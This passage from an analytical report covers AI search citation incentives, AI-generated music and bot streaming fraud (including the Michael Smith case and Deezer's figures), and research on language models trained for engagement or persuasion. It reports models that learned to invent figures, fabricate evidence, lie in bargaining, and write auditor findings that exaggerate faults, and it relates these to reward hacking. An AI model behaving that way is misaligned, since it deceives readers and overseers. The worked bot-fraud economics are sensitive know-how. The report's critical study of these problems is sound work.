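| Winner-takes-all | May never settle | May never settle |
| Softmax | Can go on forever if the formula is steep, but settled in every simulation | Can go on forever, and settled less often the fewer pages the answer used |
| Linear | Always settles | May never settle, and settled less often the fewer pages the answer used |

A small example with invented numbers shows why. Pages lie on a line from 0 (very technical) to 1 (very simple). Publisher A starts at 0.1 and publisher B at 0.9. The model's own answer z is 0.5, α is 0.5 and λ is 4. The answer uses both pages, and the page nearer to 0.5 is also nearer to the answer.

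Under winner-takes-all, A can take all the credit by moving to 0.11, at almost no cost. B responds by moving to 0.88, and both keep moving towards the middle. Moving all the way to 0.5 costs each of them 4 × 0.4² = 0.64. If both get there, they split the credit, and each loses 0.14 (0.5 − 0.64). One of them then goes back to their original page. The other no longer needs to be at 0.5 and moves back towards their own starting point to save costs, which lets the first one compete again.

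Under the linear rule with the steepest slope the model allows, A's best position is about 0.12 and B's is about 0.88, whatever the other does, so each makes one small change and stops. They have no reason to keep trying to outdo each other, because a slight edit can never win the whole prize.

The linear guarantee holds only if the answer draws on every publisher's page, which is possible for a specialist service with a fixed set of sources but not for the open web. Real AI search retrieves a handful of pages, and a page that just misses the cut-off contributes nothing to the answer. In simulations with five publishers and up to 1,000 rounds, winner-takes-all competition almost never reached a stable outcome.

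Stability isn't necessarily better for users. Dekel and colleagues measure how close the answer is to the question and how close the credited pages are to the answer. Winner-takes-all usually did best on both because publishers kept competing to be relevant, but they had to rewrite their pages constantly. The other two rules left publishers better off. Giving sources more weight led publishers to change their pages less and made the answers less relevant to the question.

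The model assumes that publishers care about what their pages originally said. A content farm has little reason to, so its λ is close to zero. In the two-publisher example, setting λ to zero makes both pages move to 0.5 and stay there under either rule. The pages then match what the language model would have written without sources, so citing them adds no independent support. Relevance also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a page about an invented concept can be perfectly relevant to a question about that concept, and the answer would still count as a success in the model.

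## AI-generated music on streaming services

Most of the producers described so far needed real people to look at what they made. TAG found that even AI slop websites had a smaller share of bot visits than other sites. On music streaming services, a producer can fake the audience as well as generate the songs. Deezer, a French service that detects and labels AI-generated music, judged that up to 85 per cent of plays of such tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. Most of these plays probably came from bots that play songs over and over to collect royalties.

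### How a shared royalty pool pays

TikTok and Facebook pay each producer according to that producer's qualified views. A streaming service typically sets aside a percentage of its revenue and divides this pool among rights holders according to their share of all plays. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), the indictment in a streaming fraud case, describes two such pools, one for songwriters and publishers and one for performers and record companies. A play often earns less than a cent.

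Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has a monthly pool of $4 million and its listeners play 1 billion songs a month. A producer then sets up 1,000 bot accounts that each play 600 songs a day, adding 18 million plays over 30 days.

| | Without bots | With bots |
|---|---|---|
| Total plays | 1,000 million | 1,018 million |
| Pay per play | 0.400 cents | 0.393 cents |
| Income of a musician with 1 million real plays | $4,000 | $3,929 |
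| Income of the producer with bots | $0 | $70,727 |

The service pays out $4 million either way, so the producer's income comes entirely out of other musicians' shares. Each musician loses less than 2 per cent, which they would hardly notice.

The scheme is profitable because a bot plays far more songs than a person. If each account costs $3 a month, the producer spends $3,000 on 1,000 accounts and gets back more than 20 times as much. A service could instead divide each subscriber's fee only among the musicians that subscriber played. A $3 account could then never return more than $3, however many songs it played, and fraud would be profitable only with stolen accounts or free trials.

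The producer also has to avoid attention. If the bots played only ten songs, each would get 60,000 plays a day, and the service might become suspicious because the songs were otherwise unknown. Spread over 20,000 songs, the same plays come to 30 a day for each song. Before music generators existed, few people could get hold of 20,000 songs.

### The Michael Smith case

Smith, a musician from North Carolina, ran a scheme of this kind from 2017 to 2024. He registered thousands of accounts under false names, mostly on family plans because they cost less per person, and used software to make them play his songs continuously. In October 2017 he calculated that 1,040 accounts, each playing 636 songs a day, would produce 661,440 daily plays. At half a cent per play, they would earn $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. Each account would play a song every two and a quarter minutes, day and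 night, and earn about $95 a month.

His main problem was a shortage of songs. He used a music publicist's catalogue and later tried to sell fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote in 2019.

By then Smith had begun working with the head of an AI music company, who agreed to supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for the greater of $2,000 or 15 per cent of the revenue. At the minimum payment, a song cost between 20 cents and $2. The supplier told him that the songs were not music but "instant music". Smith gave the files random titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and invented artists such as "Calm Baseball".

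In February 2024 Smith boasted of more than 4 billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019, or about 0.3 cents a play. If he had 200,000 songs, each would have averaged about 11 plays a day, which is unremarkable for an obscure artist. A distributor told him in 2018 that several services had reported his songs for fake plays, and a streaming service accused him in 2019. He denied the accusations and continued for years.

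Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). The Justice Department calls the case its first criminal case of AI-assisted streaming fraud. Smith must also forfeit several million dollars and spend two years under supervision after his release (Cowen, *Music Streaming Fraudster Gets 18 Months in Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors put his royalties at more than $8 million, less than the $10 million in the indictment. They had asked for a sentence closer to four years (Cooke, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, 2026).

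The scheme did not need a ranking system, because the bots streamed Smith's songs directly. It began before he had any AI-generated music. The royalty pool gave him the motive, and cheap AI generation let him expand. Listeners' tastes had no influence on which songs he kept, so the selection pressure came from the services' fraud checks, which favoured large catalogues and songs plausible enough to escape notice.

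### What Deezer receives and what people play

Deezer began running its own AI detector on new music in January 2025 and has published figures regularly since. The table uses Deezer's announcements, except for the January 2026 row, which comes from Music Business Worldwide's *75000 ai generated tracks now flood deezer daily*. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Month | AI-generated tracks a day | Share of all uploads | Other tracks a day |
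|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% at peak | About 90,000 |

Uploads of music that is not AI-generated have stayed near 90,000 a day, so AI-generated tracks have added to the supply of new music without visibly replacing the rest. The low value for September 2025 may come from the rounded figures in Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025).

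Few people play these tracks. In June 2025, Deezer (2025) reported that they accounted for about 0.5 per cent of plays on its service, that up to 70 per cent of those plays were fraudulent, and that most of the tracks were never played. By April 2026, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), their share of plays had risen to between 1 and 3 per cent, and 85 per cent of their plays in 2025 had been fraudulent. If that portion still holds, genuine plays of AI-generated tracks make up 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all plays on Deezer.

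Bots also play human-made music. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) puts fraudulent plays at 8 per cent of all plays in 2025. Even if AI-generated tracks received 3 per cent of all plays and 85 per cent of those were fake, they would account for about 2.6 of the 8 percentage points, and at least two thirds of fraudulent plays would be of other music.

Deezer reports these figures about its own service, and it has sold its detector to others since January 2026, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking large and its remedy looking successful. It says the detector misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made ones. At current volumes, that would mean missing about 180 tracks a day and wrongly flagging up to nine. The detector looks for inaudible traces that particular generators leave in the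 sound, so its accuracy could fall when a new generator appears. It covers only fully AI-generated tracks, not songs in which a musician used AI for some parts.

### Spotify's rules on spam

The law firm Venable (2026) cites an unnamed streaming service that removed more than 75 million spam tracks in 12 months, a figure Spotify announced in September 2025. That is about 205,000 tracks a day, roughly twice the number Deezer was receiving from all sources at the time. The figure does not measure AI-generated music, because Spotify probably removed many older tracks as well as new ones, and spam includes duplicates and other material that people made without AI.

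In the same announcement, Spotify said it would introduce a filter to identify uploaders who use tactics such as mass uploads, duplicates and very short tracks, and would stop recommending their music. It also tightened its rules against imitating an artist's voice without permission and supported a standard for disclosing AI use in song credits. Spotify did not ban AI-generated music, and its filter depends on how uploaders behave, whereas Deezer stops recommending tracks because of how they were made.

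Since 2024, Spotify has also required a track to have at least 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months to earn recording royalties. This removes the small payments that make it worthwhile to release cheaply made tracks that few people play. At 0.4 cents a play, a generated track with 500 plays would otherwise earn $2, many times what it might cost to make.

The threshold is a weaker defence against bots. Repeated for a year, the 18 million monthly plays in the example above would bring up to 216,000 tracks to the threshold, at fewer than three plays a day each. The rule may even help operators work out how thinly they can spread their plays. Spotify also charges labels and distributors for tracks with flagrant fake plays, which gives them a reason to check their customers.

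### Uploads after Deezer stopped recommending AI tracks

If producers make AI-generated music mainly because ranking systems give it an audience, they should make less of it when a service stops recommending it. Deezer seems to offer a natural test. On 24 January 2025, it said it aimed to exclude AI-generated tracks from recommendations (Deezer, 2025). On 16 April, it said it was "already removing" them from algorithmic recommendations (Deezer, 2025), so the change came between those dates. By June, it was also excluding them from its editorial playlists.

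Daily uploads rose from 20,000 tracks in April 2025 to 75,000 a year later and 90,000 in June 2026. They grew by about 3,700 tracks a month between the January and April 2025 announcements, and by about 4,600 a month over the following year. Percentage growth slowed, from doubling in under three months to doubling about every six months.

The latest figures are harder to interpret. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) gives "nearly 90,000" a day in October, the same as in July, so growth may have stopped or Deezer may have reused the number. Deezer also reports detecting 13.4 million AI-generated tracks in 2025 and more than 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026. The difference works out to about 118,000 a day in the first eight months of 2026, well above the published daily rates. Deezer does not explain the gap, though it may have found older tracks it had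 missed.

The rise after April 2025 is weak evidence that ranking doesn't matter, because Deezer is small. It had 9.7 million subscribers that month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *AI music invasion doubles on Deezer*, while Spotify had well over 200 million. Musicians can upload to either service only through labels or distribution companies, which usually send the same track to many services at once. A producer hoping for recommendations on Spotify had no reason to leave Deezer out, since including it costs almost nothing. Uploads to Deezer therefore mostly reflect the rewards available elsewhere.

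The same objection applies to payment. Uploads grew even though Deezer already excludes the fraudulent plays it detects from royalties, but this doesn't show that producers are indifferent to money.

Deezer's figures on plays also don't show what its policy achieved. Deezer attributes the small audience for AI-generated tracks to their exclusion from recommendations, but its first published figure for their share of plays dates from June 2025, after the exclusion had begun. The audience might have been just as small before.

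Excluding AI-generated tracks from recommendations also raises the proportion of their plays that are fraudulent. Suppose bots make 85 of every 100 plays of these tracks and people make 15. If recommendations would have increased human plays tenfold, to 150, the same 85 bot plays would be 36 per cent of the total. Deezer calls it evident that uploaders' main purpose is fraud, but a few operators with many bots could produce most of the plays while thousands of other people upload songs that nobody hears.

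### Signs of a real audience

Some listeners come across AI-generated music on services that have not excluded it. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57 per cent of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the accompanying survey of eight countries, 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had none.

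The 57 per cent figure shows that AI-generated songs reach many people, but not that anyone listens to a lot of them. If each person brought 500 songs, and every song had the same independent chance of being AI-generated, a rate of one in 600 would produce that figure. This is about 0.17 per cent, close to AI music's genuine share of plays on Deezer. People who switch services may also differ from those who stay. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) covers a report by the entertainment data company Luminate that found falling interest in AI music.

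Recommendations could still matter a great deal to some producers. In the Associated Press' *Music streaming service Deezer adds AI song tags in fight against fraud*, Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, describes fraudsters who upload large numbers of songs and then try to get them onto playlists or into recommendations. Fake plays could help them do this if a ranking system counts those plays as real. The producer would then also earn from real listeners, and removing the track from recommendations would cut off that income.

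The Smith case shows that payment and cheap production can sustain a large supply of music without help from ranking. It doesn't show how many of the 90,000 tracks a day come from operations like his. A hobbyist who generates a song for a friend's birthday might upload it without hoping for money or recommendations, while a producer of background music for sleeping or studying depends heavily on both.

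A service much larger than Deezer could separate these motives by experiment. It could stop recommending AI-generated tracks from one randomly chosen group of distributors' customers, stop paying for them in a second group, and change nothing for a third. If uploads fell only in the second group, ranking would matter little. Deezer's newer measures change several things at once, so they cannot separate the causes. In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would delete AI-generated tracks used for fraud, along with any that nobody has played for six months. An operator could avoid the second rule by having a bot play each track once every few months.

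## Language models trained to win engagement

In the cases so far, producers changed their prompts, formats and subjects but did not change the model. A producer can also train the model on audience response, so that it writes more of what wins. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how such training affects a model's honesty. They had two language models write social media posts about news articles, had a simulated audience choose between posts, and trained each model on its winning posts. After training, both models won more often, and one also invented figures nearly three times as often.

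The title refers to Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, about competitions in which everyone gives up something valuable to keep up with rivals. If one influencer trains a model this way, others have a reason to do the same. Once they all do, each wins about as often as before, but readers get less accurate posts. El and Zou, of Stanford University, later presented the paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference.

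### How El and Zou trained the models

The two models were Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, in versions with about 8 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. El and Zou prompted them to write a post that would get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts". They trained the models on 1,024 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and tested them on another 1,024.

For each training article, the model wrote two posts, writing out some reasoning before each. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then played 20 characters, who read both posts, wrote down their thoughts and chose one to "like". The characters came from a dataset of short biographies. The paper shows two of them, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film comedy *Galaxy Quest*.

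El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the post that most characters preferred, together with the reasoning that led to it, and discards the other. Training then minimizes

loss = −average of log P(winning post | article)

where P is the probability that the model gives to writing that post about that article. Minimizing the loss makes the model more likely to write similar posts. A post that wins by 11 votes to 9 counts as much as one that wins by 20 to 0.

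The second method, text feedback, also uses the characters' thoughts. The model learns to write the winning post and to predict what each of the 20 characters thought of the pair:

loss = rejection fine-tuning loss − λ × average of [log P(thought 1 | article, both posts) + … + log P(thought 20 | article, both posts)]

El and Zou set λ, the weight on these predictions, to 1. They hoped a model that could predict why readers liked a post would learn which parts of it had worked.

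One training run took one to two hours on a single graphics processor. If the processor rents for $3 an hour, a run costs at most $6 plus the cost of the simulated audience, so a content farm could easily afford it.

### Results for social media posts

El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its untrained version on the test articles, with the same simulated audience. They used GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, to check the posts for two kinds of harm. It flagged disinformation when a post contained a number or statistic that was not in the article, and unsafe encouragement when a post promoted dangerous or illegal acts.

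| Model | Training | Wins against untrained version | Posts with disinformation | Posts with unsafe encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | – | 1.66% | 1.60% |
| Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 3.97% | 1.69% |
| Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | 4.79% | 1.86% |
| Llama | None | – | 7.78% | 0.98% |
| Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 6.64% | 1.24% |
| Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | 5.53% | 1.37% |

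The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent under text feedback. That is a rise from about 17 posts to 49 in a test set of 1,024. Llama also won more often after training, but its disinformation fell by more than a quarter, from about 80 posts to 57. Unsafe encouragement changed by at most four posts in 1,024.

The abstract calls Qwen's 57.5 per cent win rate a 7.5 per cent "engagement boost". That figure is the lead, in percentage points, over an even split in a choice between two posts. It does not mean the posts would get 7.5 per cent more likes on a real platform, where each competes with hundreds of others for a place in the feed.

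In one example of how the errors arise, an article about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, reported at least 78 deaths. The post from the untrained model, Qwen or Llama, gave no figure, the post from the model trained by rejection fine-tuning gave 78, and the post from the model trained on text feedback gave 80. The characters saw only the posts, so none of them could tell that 80 was wrong. If 12 of the 20 had preferred such a post during training, the model would have learned from it just as it would from an accurate one.

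### Sales and elections

El and Zou ran the same experiment with sales pitches for electronics and with campaign statements for real political candidates. Llama's sales pitches won about 56 per cent of comparisons after either kind of training. The share of its pitches that GPT-4o judged deceptive rose from 2.28 per cent to 2.41 per cent with rejection fine-tuning and 2.60 per cent with text feedback, or one and three more pitches in 1,024 respectively. After training, one pitch described a watch case as "silicone", a material that the product description did not mention. Qwen's deceptive pitches rose from 0.91 per cent to as much as 1.43 per cent, while its win rate rose by at most half a point.

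In elections, the trained models won 52 to 55 per cent of comparisons. The share of statements with invented figures rose from 5.7 to about 7 per cent for Qwen and from 5.1 to 6.4 per cent for Llama. Populist language, which GPT-4o identified from phrases such as "take back", initially appeared in about a quarter of all statements and rose by 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points. Some readers will not consider this a harm, since a candidate can use populist language sincerely and truthfully.

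The abstract combines results from different models or methods in these two tasks. The 6.3 per cent gain in sales came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, but the 14.0 per cent rise in deception came from Llama with text feedback. In elections, the 4.9-point gain came from Llama, but the rises in disinformation and populism came from Qwen. The social media figures all come from one model and method.

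El and Zou also tested the sales result on people. They showed 40 participants, 38 of whom passed the attention checks, pairs of descriptions for 49 products. One description in each pair came from the untrained Llama and the other from the version trained on text feedback. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, close to the 55.9 per cent in the simulation.

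This is useful evidence that the simulated audience predicted human choices, but it is less certain than the paper's significance test implies. The test treats the 925 choices as independent, although 19 people judged each pair. If all 19 always agreed, the experiment would amount to 49 independent results, and a 56 per cent share could easily arise by chance. The effective number of independent results is somewhere between 49 and 925. Participants also spent no money and only said which description would make them more likely to buy. El and Zou did not run a similar test for social media posts.

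### How far the measurements can be trusted

El and Zou write that harm increased in nine out of ten cases. They measured five kinds of harm in two models under two training methods, and harm rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons. Both exceptions were for Llama's disinformation on social media, one with each training method.

They repeated the experiments with a second simulated audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether each person lived in a city. The gains in win rate were similar or larger, but harm rose in only 13 of the 20 comparisons. On social media it rose in two of eight, against six of eight for the first audience. The next table shows the share of posts with disinformation for both audiences.

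| Model | Audience | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Biographies | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Qwen | Demographics | 2.70% | 2.38% | 4.79% |
| Llama | Biographies | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Llama | Demographics | 5.86% | 4.39% | 5.66% |

After text feedback, 4.79 per cent of Qwen's posts contained invented figures for both audiences, yet the reported increase is 188.6 per cent for one and 77.4 per cent for the other. The increases differ only because the untrained model's rates differed. That model had never learned from either audience, so its two rates should differ only by chance in which posts it wrote. Percentage increases from such a low base are unstable, so it is safer to say that text feedback added two to three posts with invented figures per 100.

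El and Zou report a small margin of error for the 188.6 per cent, but it comes from running GPT-4o three times over the same posts, so it leaves out the variation that new posts or a new training run would bring. Qwen's rise under text feedback still looks real, because an increase from 17 posts to 49 is far more than chance would normally produce, and it recurred with the second audience. Llama's results show no sign of the same effect. With text feedback, all four rates started between 1.7 and 7.8 per cent and ended between 4.8 and 5.7. The training may have pushed both models towards a similar style with a similar number of figures, although four results are too few to be sure.

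The test for disinformation is also narrow. It counts a death toll rounded from 78 to 80 but misses an invented quotation or a misleading account of who was to blame. A model could improve its score by leaving out numbers. El and Zou compared GPT-4o's disinformation verdicts with their own on 20 posts and agreed on 18. That is reassuring about obvious cases, but half of the 20 posts were chosen as positive examples, while disinformation is rare in the full set. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged one clean post in every 100, these errors would make up more than half of Qwen's original 1.66 per cent, and a check on ten clean posts would probably not reveal that error rate.

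The paper's argument about a race to the bottom goes beyond what the experiment tested. Each model competed only against its own second draft during training and its untrained self afterwards. No rival trained in response, the audience never learned to distrust anyone, and training consisted of one pass through 1,024 examples. On X, a predicted report lowers a post's score by a large number of points, but the simulated characters could only prefer one post to another. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalize invented facts because they have knowledge that the simulation lacks.

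### Simulated audiences and real votes

The value of the social media result depends on whether GPT-4o-mini's preferences match people's. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt that they do in *Too Good to Be Real?* They collected 1.17 million answers to about 26,000 questions on Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu, and ranked the answers to each question by votes. They then asked four language models to write answers aimed at different levels of engagement.

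When the models aimed for higher engagement, they added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Real voters favored emotional and vividly written answers, and slightly disfavored explicit reasoning. Zhang and colleagues fitted a formula to the models' answers, but its rank correlation with real engagement was −0.07, which is practically no relation. When they asked four models to rank real answers, three did no better than chance, and the fourth, Claude, reached a correlation of only 0.18.

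This seems to conflict with El and Zou's sales test, in which people agreed with the simulation, but the results can be reconciled. Zhang and colleagues also showed 100 people pairs of answers side by side. In 60 per cent of comparisons, people preferred the AI-written answer to the real one, although they nearly always recognized the real one as more human. People who compare two texts carefully may judge much as a language model does, while people scrolling through a site vote differently. A model trained on a simulated audience could therefore do well in a survey and worse in a feed. The harms might differ too, since training on real votes would be more likely to make a model's writing emotionally charged.

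A platform could build a much better simulation than 20 characters from a dataset. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at ByteDance, built one from a short-video platform's logs in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*. Using 636 million engagement events from 2.5 million users, they trained a version of Qwen3 to predict from the last 150 events in a person's history whether that person would like, share, save, dislike or comment on a new video. They then used the simulated users to train a smaller model by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward.

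The smaller model learned to recommend items, not to write them. But the simulator can make a prediction for any item described in text, so a company could use it to reward a generator in much the same way. Producers outside the platform could not do this because the logs are private.

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) came closer to training a language model on real engagement. They took about 400,000 Reddit comments and labelled a comment successful if it scored at least 40 per cent as much as the comment it replied to. They trained a small model to predict this label from the text of the conversation, and it was right 71 per cent of the time. They then used its predictions as the reward for six other models, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, training each once on ordinary chat conversations and once on Reddit conversations.

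After training on ordinary chat with a reward learned from real votes, all six models did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Their scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so the models had not simply forgotten what they knew. Toxic language fell in five of the six and stayed about the same in the other. These results are more mixed than El and Zou's title suggests.

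In Scott and Roberts's results, three of the six models improved on TruthfulQA when trained on Reddit conversations, one of them from −23.2 to −5.4 on a scale where higher is better. This contradicts their statement that truthfulness fell under all conditions. They also did not train a model on an unrelated reward to show how much of the decline comes from reinforcement learning in general.

Training on social media text can make a model less truthful even without a reward for engagement. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that models trained on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did worse on TruthfulQA, and that models trained on a similar amount of Reddit text declined about as much. This effect cannot explain the losses in Scott and Roberts' chat experiment, because the six models in it never trained on Reddit text.

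In *KARMA*, when Scott and Roberts gave the predictor the forum's name and the time of posting as well as the text, it predicted votes more accurately, but the language model trained on its predictions got worse. Toxicity in the smallest Falcon model rose from 0.058 before training to 0.100, whereas the text-only reward had reduced it to 0.041. A platform's own engagement model uses far more information of this kind, so training a language model on it might give even worse results.

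Producers can also train a model directly on posts that did well, without using a reward. *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025) trained a model on the most-liked comments under climate videos. Its comments scored 7.25 for predicted likes, compared with 2.20 for a model trained on random comments. A model trained on extreme climate denial scored 2.37, so extreme content alone gained almost nothing. These scores come from comparing new comments with old ones, and no real user saw the output.

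The largest study from a live platform is observational. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, which covers LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026, concludes that undisclosed AI use brings authors more engagement, even though people say they dislike AI slop. This gives authors a reason to use AI, but the study does not show what would happen to accuracy if they trained their models on the audience's response. No published experiment appears to have repeated El and Zou's social media test on a real platform.

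### Longer training, stronger models and rivals that adapt

Several experiments from 2026 relax El and Zou's other limits, but their models try to win an argument or a deal rather than likes. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used 100 steps of reinforcement learning to train small Qwen3 models as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. A larger Qwen model played the juror. The prosecutor spoke three times, and its reward was almost entirely the increase in the juror's belief that the defendant was guilty.

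Before training, the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor raised a juror's belief in the defendant's guilt from 10 per cent to about 59 per cent. After training, it raised it to 96 per cent. Invented evidence also rose, from about one claim per case to more than six. Each case comes with a fixed list of evidence, so this measure covers more kinds of fabrication than El and Zou's count of unsupported numbers. The fabrication also carried over to two tasks the models had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

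The trained model used false information in 73 per cent of cases against a neutral juror and in nearly all cases against the sceptical one. This is evidence against the idea that a warier audience would make producers more honest. An audience that is hard to persuade but cannot check the evidence may reward stronger false claims.

Wei and colleagues also found that sound arguments, such as appeals to logic, were associated with larger shifts in belief. Honest persuasion was also rewarded, but the reward did not distinguish it from dishonest persuasion, and training favoured whatever method the model found first.

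*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in bargaining. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model became more deceptive when reinforcement learning rewarded it only for the value of its deals, even though the training penalized it for drifting far from its original behaviour. When buyer and seller trained against each other, they settled into a one-sided outcome that destroyed much of the value they could have shared. Unlike El and Zou's experiment, this one included a rival that adapted, but that did not restore honesty.

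Users of large commercial models usually cannot retrain them, but they can rewrite their instructions. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with six leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Pairs of models bid for contracts in 50 scenarios, and GPT-4o, as the client, chose a winner without seeing the bidders' actual abilities. Each model then reviewed the contest and revised its own strategy.

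Where the rules allowed deception, the Qwen model's win rate rose from 12 to 56 per cent after one revision, and it made more false claims. But even without permission to deceive, the models included at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of their first bids. The study is therefore stronger evidence that these models became better at lying to win than that competition taught them to lie.

Selection can produce such changes even without learning from feedback. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), a population of AI agents drifted towards using fewer tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) and doing less accurate work, even though the researchers had not told the agents how payment worked or given them any feedback.

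### Instructions and penalties

Harm increased even though the prompts told the models to be faithful, which El and Zou take as a sign of fragile safeguards. The instruction did not hold Qwen's error rate steady while the training rewarded something else. But nothing in the training enforced the instruction. The characters could not see the article, so a false figure never lost a post a vote. El and Zou also did not train a model without the instruction, so the experiment cannot show how much it helped. About 95 per cent of Qwen's posts still contained no invented figures after training with text feedback.

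A model that breaks an instruction to be truthful may not know it is doing so. Wei and colleagues gave their models claims that the models had invented and asked whether each was a true fact about the case. Versions with more training accepted more of the false claims, even though a fixed version could spot the later inventions more easily. The models did even worse when they had to answer mid-trial, as the prosecutor. Some of the fabrication was therefore closer to error than to deliberate deceit, and an instruction to be truthful can do little about errors the model does not recognize. Training the models to detect fabrications also did not reliably make them more honest.

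Deducting from the reward for each dishonest tactic worked better. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining this penalty with instructions that described acceptable tactics and a small amount of training on clean examples. With all three, the small Qwen models did about as well on this balance as OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about headlines, using a system with one control that makes a headline more engaging and another that suppresses clickbait. With both switched on, the headlines stayed faithful to the article and still scored higher for engagement, which the researchers take as evidence that clickbait is avoidable.

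Penalizing false claims requires someone who can identify them. Wei and colleagues could check claims against the list of evidence for every trial, and a system that writes headlines can check them against the article. A platform that ranks posts by likes and replies usually has no such source. A producer who has one loses engagement by applying the penalty if rivals do not.

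## What the cases imply for AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. A standard worry is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Content farms have publicly exploited ranking systems in a similar way for years, on a very large scale. El and Zou's experiment combined the two problems by training a model on predicted engagement. Most producers are people, though, so the value of their behaviour as evidence about AI depends on how closely the two situations match.

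### Ranking as a reward signal

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each part of this loop has a counterpart on a platform.

| Part of the loop | Training a model | Running a platform |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer wants | Useful, honest work | Satisfied users and advertising revenue |
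| Reward signal | The grader's score | The ranking score and the pay that follows from it |
| What adapts | The model's parameters | What producers make, and which of them stay and attract imitators |
| Repair to the reward | A new grader or scoring formula | New ranking weights, payment terms or labelling rules |
| Check for cheating | A monitor that reads the model's work | A detector such as Google's S-CTS |

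The mathematics is similar too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt and strengthens those that beat the group's average. If a behaviour appears in a share π of answers, and those answers score Ā above the average, then with each batch it gains

increase in log-weight = c × π × Ā

where c depends on the training recipe. The team found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning, combined with its advantage under the reward, predicted its growth better than the frequency alone. They call the result a replicator-type equation, which puts it in the same family as the rule that let format B overtake format A in the five-cent example. The factor π makes a difference, however. In the five-cent example, B's odds grow 1.8-fold each round however rare B is, whereas under GRPO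 a rare behaviour gets only a small push until it becomes more common.

Platforms and AI laboratories also repair bad incentives in similar ways. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 as an auditor that questions another model to find hidden faults. When they rewarded auditors for how concerning the findings looked, or for identifying a planted fault, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions they had not established. Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and added models with no planted fault to keep false alarms rare. The auditor trained this way matched the larger Claude Opus 4.6. YouTube made the same kind of repair when it reworded its rule on mass-produced videos. But a laboratory can discard a model that learned from a bad reward, while YouTube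 had to apply its new wording to the producers that the old rules had left in business.

### When producers know the measure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which a proxy stops tracking its goal. Two matter most here. The regressional kind needs no cheating. If

measure = goal + noise

then the items with the highest measure also tend to have lucky noise, so they are less good than they look. The adversarial kind requires someone with different aims, who acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link to the goal.

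An invented example shows how much worse the adversarial kind can be. Suppose a platform's measure of each post is its benefit to users plus noise, both of which vary across posts with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the platform promotes the 1 per cent of posts with the highest measure, their average benefit is about 1.9. That is less than the 2.7 it would get if it could measure benefit directly, but far more than the 0 it would get by picking posts at random.

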